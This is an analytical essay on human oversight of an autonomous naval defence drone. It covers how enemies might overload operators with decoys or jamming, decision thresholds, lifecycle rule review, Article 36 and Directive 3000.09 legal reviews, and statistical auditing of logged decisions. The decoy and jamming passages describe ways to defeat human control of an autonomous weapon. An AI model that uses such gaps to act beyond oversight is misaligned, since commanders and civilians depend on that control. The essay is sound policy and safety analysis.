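An enemy who knows that the drone stops to ask can send decoys to keep its operator busy. If ten unlit decoys arrive together and the operator needs two minutes for each, the last answer comes after 20 minutes. A hostile boat travelling at 30 knots covers ten nautical miles in that time. It would help if the drone referred the fastest and closest boats first and flew closer or sounded a warning while it waited, but enough decoys would still overwhelm one operator.

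The drone should not go back to attacking on its own when its operator is overloaded, because that would let the enemy decide when human control ends. An enemy who wanted to discredit the ships' defenders could overload the operator with decoys while the fishing fleet was coming home, then film what the drone did. The same danger arises if jamming lowers the threshold for an attack.

No referral condition can work when communications are jammed. A drone that can't ask can instead raise its threshold for attacking, which is better than carrying on unchanged or giving up. For a boat rated at 0.92, holding fire has an expected loss only 0.20 higher than attacking if the original weights of 9 to 1 still hold. If the commander's weights have become 19 to 1, attacking has an expected loss 0.60 higher than holding fire. Holding fire is therefore better if there is more than a 25% chance that the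 weights have changed to 19 to 1. For a boat rated at 0.99, attacking is better under both sets of weights, and holding fire could expose the ships to serious harm. With a higher threshold, a drone out of contact therefore keeps most of its value against obvious attackers, but the ships would have to rely on their other defences against a well-disguised boat.

Frequent requests may be a more serious problem than jamming, because they occur on every patrol and not only when an enemy is near. If forty drones each ask three questions an hour, one operator receives a question every 30 seconds. After a few hours, the answers may be little better than guesses. At that point the off-switch game is no longer a reason to defer to the operator, because deferring helps only if the human is right more often than the machine would be alone.

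Designers can reduce the number of requests by having the drones ask about the rule instead of about each boat. One answer to "Are the evacuees aboard?" applies to all forty drones and every boat they meet until the evacuees move again. An operator could give that answer at 15:55, before the link fails. But somebody still has to look at each boat to tell whether its crew is fishing or attacking.

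## Reviewing and approving rules over their lifetime

The anchorage commander's threshold lasts one day, but the same drone may patrol for years. In that time engineers will update its software, officers will be replaced, and the traffic in the bay will change. Limits and referral conditions reduce the harm an outdated rule can do during a patrol. To find out whether a rule is outdated, a military needs a review procedure that continues after the first approval.

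### From approval to retirement

A navy might handle the drone and its rule as follows. The arrangement is invented, but most of its stages have real counterparts.

| Stage | Who signs | What they need to see | What reopens the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weapon | Senior defence officials, after a legal review | Tests in realistic conditions | New targets, surroundings or software |
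| The permitted range of thresholds, 0.80 to 0.99 | The fleet commander | How the drone behaves at both ends of the range | A request for a threshold outside it |
| The day's rule, 0.90 | The anchorage commander | The ratio of 9 to 1, the reasons for it and the expected traffic | The 20:00 deadline, or a new commander |
| The audit | Officers who didn't write the rule | A sample of logged decisions | More disagreement than the fleet commander agreed to accept |
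| Retirement | The fleet commander | Confirmation that no drone still carries the rule | A proposal to use it again |

The senior officials never see the 0.90 threshold, and the anchorage commander can't judge how good the drone's classifier is. Each may assume that the other has checked how the threshold and classifier work together, so the fleet commander's stage requires somebody to look at the decisions that a particular threshold and classifier produce.

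Withdrawing a rule should be easier than approving one. Any officer in a drone's chain of command should be able to suspend its permission to attack without proving that the rule is wrong, but only the person who approved the rule, or a superior, should be able to restore it. A needless suspension can be serious if an attack comes while it is in force, but a superior can reverse it quickly. A suspension order reaches only the drones that are in contact. If 34 of 40 drones confirm it, somebody has to keep track of the other six until they land.

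Retiring a rule takes some care because staff reuse old files. A rule written for a week when the fishing fleet was in port could be reused the next summer, when the fleet is at sea. The navy should keep a copy of the retired rule for investigators but make sure that no drone can load it.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

The legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the treaty. The United States isn't, but its policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them.

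The ICRC explained in its 1987 commentary that states should judge a weapon by the normal use they expect when they review it. A rifle passes, although a soldier can commit murder with it, because the soldier decides whom to shoot. Part of that decision is built into the anchorage drone. The reviewing lawyer therefore has to ask whether the drone can tell attackers from fishermen where the navy expects to use it. Trials in the open ocean are weak evidence of how well it can do this in a busy bay.

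Article 36 covers "new" weapons and sets no date for reviewing them again. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews also includes weapons that a state modifies after approving them. But the guide isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how much a software update has to change a weapon before the weapon needs another legal review.

### When an update makes a new weapon

The amount of new code is a poor test of whether an update changes the drone's attacks. An engineer could rewrite thousands of lines to save battery power without changing any attack. Retraining the classifier on new photographs might leave the rule "attack above 0.90" unchanged but raise the estimates for a whole class of boats, so that the drone attacks boats it would not have attacked before.

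Comparing decisions is more useful. Engineers can run 3,000 logged contacts through the old and new versions of the software. Suppose the old version attacks 40 boats and the new one attacks 46. The totals differ by only six, but more decisions may have changed. The new version might attack eight boats that the old one did not, and not attack two that the old one did. Officers and lawyers can examine all ten. But a replay covers only the kinds of boat the drone has already encountered, so retraining also requires new tests.

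A changed threshold is the hardest case legally. A lawyer could argue that it is a new method of warfare because it affects whom the weapon attacks, or that it needs no new review because commanders change rules of engagement all the time without repeating the weapon review. The second argument works well when people apply the rules and can notice that something has gone wrong, but a stored threshold is closer to a part of the weapon.

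A reasonable compromise is to review the whole range from 0.80 to 0.99 once, concentrating on 0.80, where the drone attacks most readily. The anchorage commander could then move from 0.90 to 0.82 by signing for the change, but moving to 0.75 would need a new legal review. Retraining would mean reviewing the range again, because a rating of 0.80 from the new classifier may not mean what it did before. The compromise fails if the drone keeps learning during a patrol, since nobody will have reviewed the version that attacks. Designers can avoid this by freezing the software before take-off and retraining it ashore.

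Suppliers can also change a system from outside. Under the White House's June 2026 memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September also require a human to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Those records would help an investigator find out what changed. But a programmer can approve a change because the code is sound, without noticing that the drone would now attack eight more boats.

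If the United States adopted the wider definition of a weapon that CSIS proposes, an update to targeting software ashore could need a weapon review even if the drone itself hadn't changed.

### Two approvals under Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is more precise than Article 36 about modified weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The department's general counsel coordinates on the legal review.

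These approvals aren't required for semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal weapons, or operator-supervised systems that attack equipment to defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones. Officials should document why each weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. The anchorage drone might be exempt while an operator supervises it, although it is doubtful that a crewed boat counts as equipment. It would lose that exemption after 16:00, when nobody supervises it.

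A modified weapon must go through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Each modified version is compared with the approved one, which gives some protection against a series of small changes, but how much depends on how the officials worded their approval. An approval for "small craft in coastal waters" would cover almost anything that could change in the anchorage, far more than one for "fast attack craft in this bay, at a threshold of at least 0.80".

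The directive also requires the armed services and the department's testing officials to provide for monitoring after a weapon enters service, to identify when a change in the design or the operational environment calls for more testing. The director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for the data they collect. This requirement would cover a retrained classifier or a new fishing season. It doesn't obviously cover the commander raising the weight on a harmless boat from 9 to 19, because neither the drone nor the bay has changed.

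NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text instead requires the department's chief digital and AI officer to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the procedure is. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 a senior official said that the department had started applying the new version but that the details were classified. The public doesn't know how many weapons have passed or failed, or whether any has come back for a second review.

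The update that President Trump ordered was due by 3 September 2026, but no new text appears to be public. The order also requires an annual review of the directive. That review would keep the policy current without requiring anyone to re-examine a particular weapon.

### Australia's system of control

In *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described a more gradual arrangement in which many people exercise control in stages. Control starts with the law and the weapon's design, continues through testing, training and the orders for a particular operation, and includes an assessment after use. Under this arrangement, approving each shot is one of several possible forms of control.

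The anchorage commander's rule and Devitt's advance control directive would both belong to the stage of preparing for an operation. If the assessment afterwards showed that the drone had attacked a fishing boat, the navy could ask which stage should have prevented it. The designers are responsible for a bad classifier, the trainers for an operator who didn't understand the alerts, and the commander for a ratio that nobody had thought about.

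Spreading control in this way works only if the stages don't all depend on the same information. If five independent checks each catch half of the faults that reach them, about 3% of faults get through all five. If the checks all rely on the same mistaken description of a hostile boat, the later ones may add nothing, and about half of the faults get through. People may also check less carefully when they know four others will look.

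Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a person to choose each target by default, could rightly object that none of the earlier stages, however well planned, has a person decide whether the drone should attack this particular boat. The Australian model is better seen as a way to reduce the number of bad rules that reach a drone. It could also be combined with the American procedure, which gives a few senior people a clear chance to refuse but depends on others to notice what happens afterwards.

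### Auditing logged decisions

A periodic audit can test whether a rule still does what commanders want. Suppose the drone has logged 3,000 decisions to attack or hold fire by the end of a season. The staff draw a random sample so that nobody can pick flattering cases. For each case, they prepare a file containing the drone's images, the boat's track, the orders in force and what headquarters knew at the time. They leave out what the drone did and, to guard against hindsight and outcome bias, what the boat turned out to be.

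At least two current commanders then judge each case separately. They say whether they would have wanted an attack and how likely they think the boat was to be hostile. The second answer helps show whether a disagreement comes from the drone's estimate or from the commander's weights.

Some disagreement is normal near the threshold. Under the choice model used earlier, the auditors should expect about five disagreements among 20 boats rated at 0.92 if the commander's weights are still 9 to 1, and about 19 if the weights have moved to 19 to 1. They can interpret the number of disagreements only if commanders judged a similar set of boats when the rule was approved.

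Clear cases should produce almost no disagreement, but even a perfect result sets only a loose limit on the true rate. Suppose the commanders agree with the drone in all 300 cases they judge. If the true rate of disagreement is r and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − r)^300.

If the true rate of disagreement is r, the chance of finding none in 300 cases is (1 − r)^300, which equals 5% when r is about 0.0099. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 1%. At a rate of 1%, about 30 of the next 3,000 decisions would be unwanted. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit, so the auditors would need about 3,000 cases without a disagreement to lower it to 0.1%. A single disagreement in 300 cases would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

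The sample may also contain very few attacks. If the drone attacked 40 of the 3,000 boats, a random sample of 300 will include about four attacks. Even if the commanders agree with all four, the disagreement rate for attacks, the decisions that matter most, could be as high as 53%. The commanders should judge all 40. If they agree with every one, that upper limit falls to about 7%. They should also judge extra boats rated close to the threshold, and use the random sample mainly to check the rest.

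The calculation assumes independent cases, but boats the drone met on the same evening shared the same light and fishing fleet. Suppose the 300 cases come from 30 evenings, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.2 between cases on the same evening. They then provide only as much information as about 107 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1% to about 2.8%. Drawing the 300 cases from more evenings would lower it. The log also omits boats the drone never detected, so the staff should compare it with another record, such as the harbour's radar.

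At three minutes a case, two commanders would need about 30 hours in total to each judge all 300 cases, which is a modest amount of time over a season. The navy should decide beforehand how much disagreement will suspend the rule, because people who like the drone can easily explain away a bad result once they have seen it.

### Cases too rare to sample

Suppose a passenger ferry passes close to an unlit boat in one of every 5,000 decisions. A sample of 300 decisions has about a 6% chance of including such a case, and the whole log of 3,000 has about a 45% chance. Reviewers could run the audit for years without learning what the drone does near a ferry.

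Simulation can supply the missing cases. Engineers could take real recordings, add a ferry, and vary its distance, the light and the boat's course to make 300 versions. If the commanders object to an attack in 12 of them, the error rate in this situation is about 4%, which would mean one bad attack in about 125,000 decisions. If hitting a ferry counts as a loss of 2,000, the fault adds an average loss of 0.016 to each decision. A fault that made the drone sink a harmless small boat once in every 1,000 decisions would add only 0.009.

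Simulated cases cover only situations that somebody has thought of. Reports of near misses are a good source of scenarios, and so are harbour pilots and fishermen, who know much better than a software team what boats do in the bay at dusk. Edited images may also lack whatever confuses the sensors in real fog or spray. The results support claims only about situations that resemble the simulated ones, so 300 good decisions near a simulated ferry don't show that the drone will recognise a real one.

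### Where policy stands

Existing policies differ a good deal in whether they require anyone to look at a weapon again once it is in use.

| Policy | Status in late 2026 | Review after deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 36 | Binding on parties to the protocol | Not explicit |
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy, with an update overdue or unpublished | Monitoring, and new approval after substantial changes |
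| US targeting doctrine | Approved in April, not public | None reported for weapons or their stored rules |
| June presidential memorandum | In force | Annual review of policies |
| Senate committee's provisions | Not yet law | Records of target selection and a database of incidents |
| British policy on AI in defence | In force since November 2024 | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| UN weapons convention | Two more years of work | No new duty |

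The April targeting doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and says commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The latest public edition, from 2018, ends its targeting cycle with an assessment of each attack. That assessment can show that a missile hit the wrong building, but it isn't designed to show that a stored threshold no longer matches what commanders want.

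According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence policy act would go further and turn the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by itself. Weapons would have to log the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and a new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Auditors could use both, although the reported provisions don't require them to ask commanders for new judgments. The testing office that would oversee much of this work faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

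As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The main obstacle was the size of the defence budget. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind much of the committee's language, is in line to chair the committee from January, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. If the provisions fail this year, Reed, one of their main supporters, will be well placed to bring them back.

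Britain reviews new weapons under Article 36 and has separate rules for military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). These apply from planning until a system leaves service and make teams responsible for managing its risks while it is in use. The rules are internal to the defence ministry, so a later government could change them without a vote in Parliament. An earlier ministry policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and accepts that people may provide it by setting a system's parameters. A threshold chosen at 07:00 could meet that standard, so the quality of later reviews matters more than it would if a person had to approve every attack.

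The international talks made limited progress. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 by giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not determined its legal status.

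Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out. For now, states have only the existing law of war and non-binding principles from 2019. One of these calls for risk assessment during the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons that use new technology.

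### Speed against binding review

The armed forces' best argument for faster reviews is that delay can kill people too, since a base waiting for approval to use a counter-drone weapon has to face enemy drones without it. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, applied this argument in his September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons. Under the memorandum, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Officials must also use relevant approvals from other services and agencies to speed up their own, according to ExecutiveGov. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, so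 the final wording may differ (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Much of this is sensible. Repeating an identical test wastes time, and an official who has to explain a refusal in writing may refuse for better reasons. But because the memorandum requires a signed explanation only for a refusal, an official who is unsure has an incentive to approve. The rule against repeating reviews also depends on somebody noticing a material change, and a change in how commanders weigh civilian deaths is easy to miss.

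The pressure for speed is likely to grow. Hegseth plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. An internal memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate committee's draft would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. That authority could make reviews faster and better informed, since the testers would know the weapons well, but the organisation responsible for getting drones into service would also be testing them.

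Critics worry that the military will set aside reviews it controls when they become inconvenient. Senator Ruben Gallego's office says he warned the Pentagon against shortening tests or weakening safeguards in a rushed revision of the directive. The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want binding international limits. A department can rewrite or waive its own policy during a war, when a commander's tolerance for civilian deaths is most likely to change and a second opinion is most valuable.

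A binding law would be harder to waive, but it could require the wrong thing. Requiring one thorough review before deployment would not address a rule that later went out of date, while requiring the same full review for every update could keep a known fault in service. Suppose the old software sinks one harmless boat a month on average and a corrected version would sink one every four months. If the navy keeps using the old version during a three-month review, it can expect to sink three harmless boats instead of 0.75.

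Grounding the drone during the review would leave the ships without its protection. It would often be better to treat updates differently depending on whether they add or remove attacks. If a replay and a short set of tests show that an update only removes attacks, the navy could install it at once and complete the review afterwards. An update that adds even one new kind of attack should wait for approval. A hasty change that made the drone too cautious would put the ships at some risk, but their crews, unlike the fishermen, have other defences.
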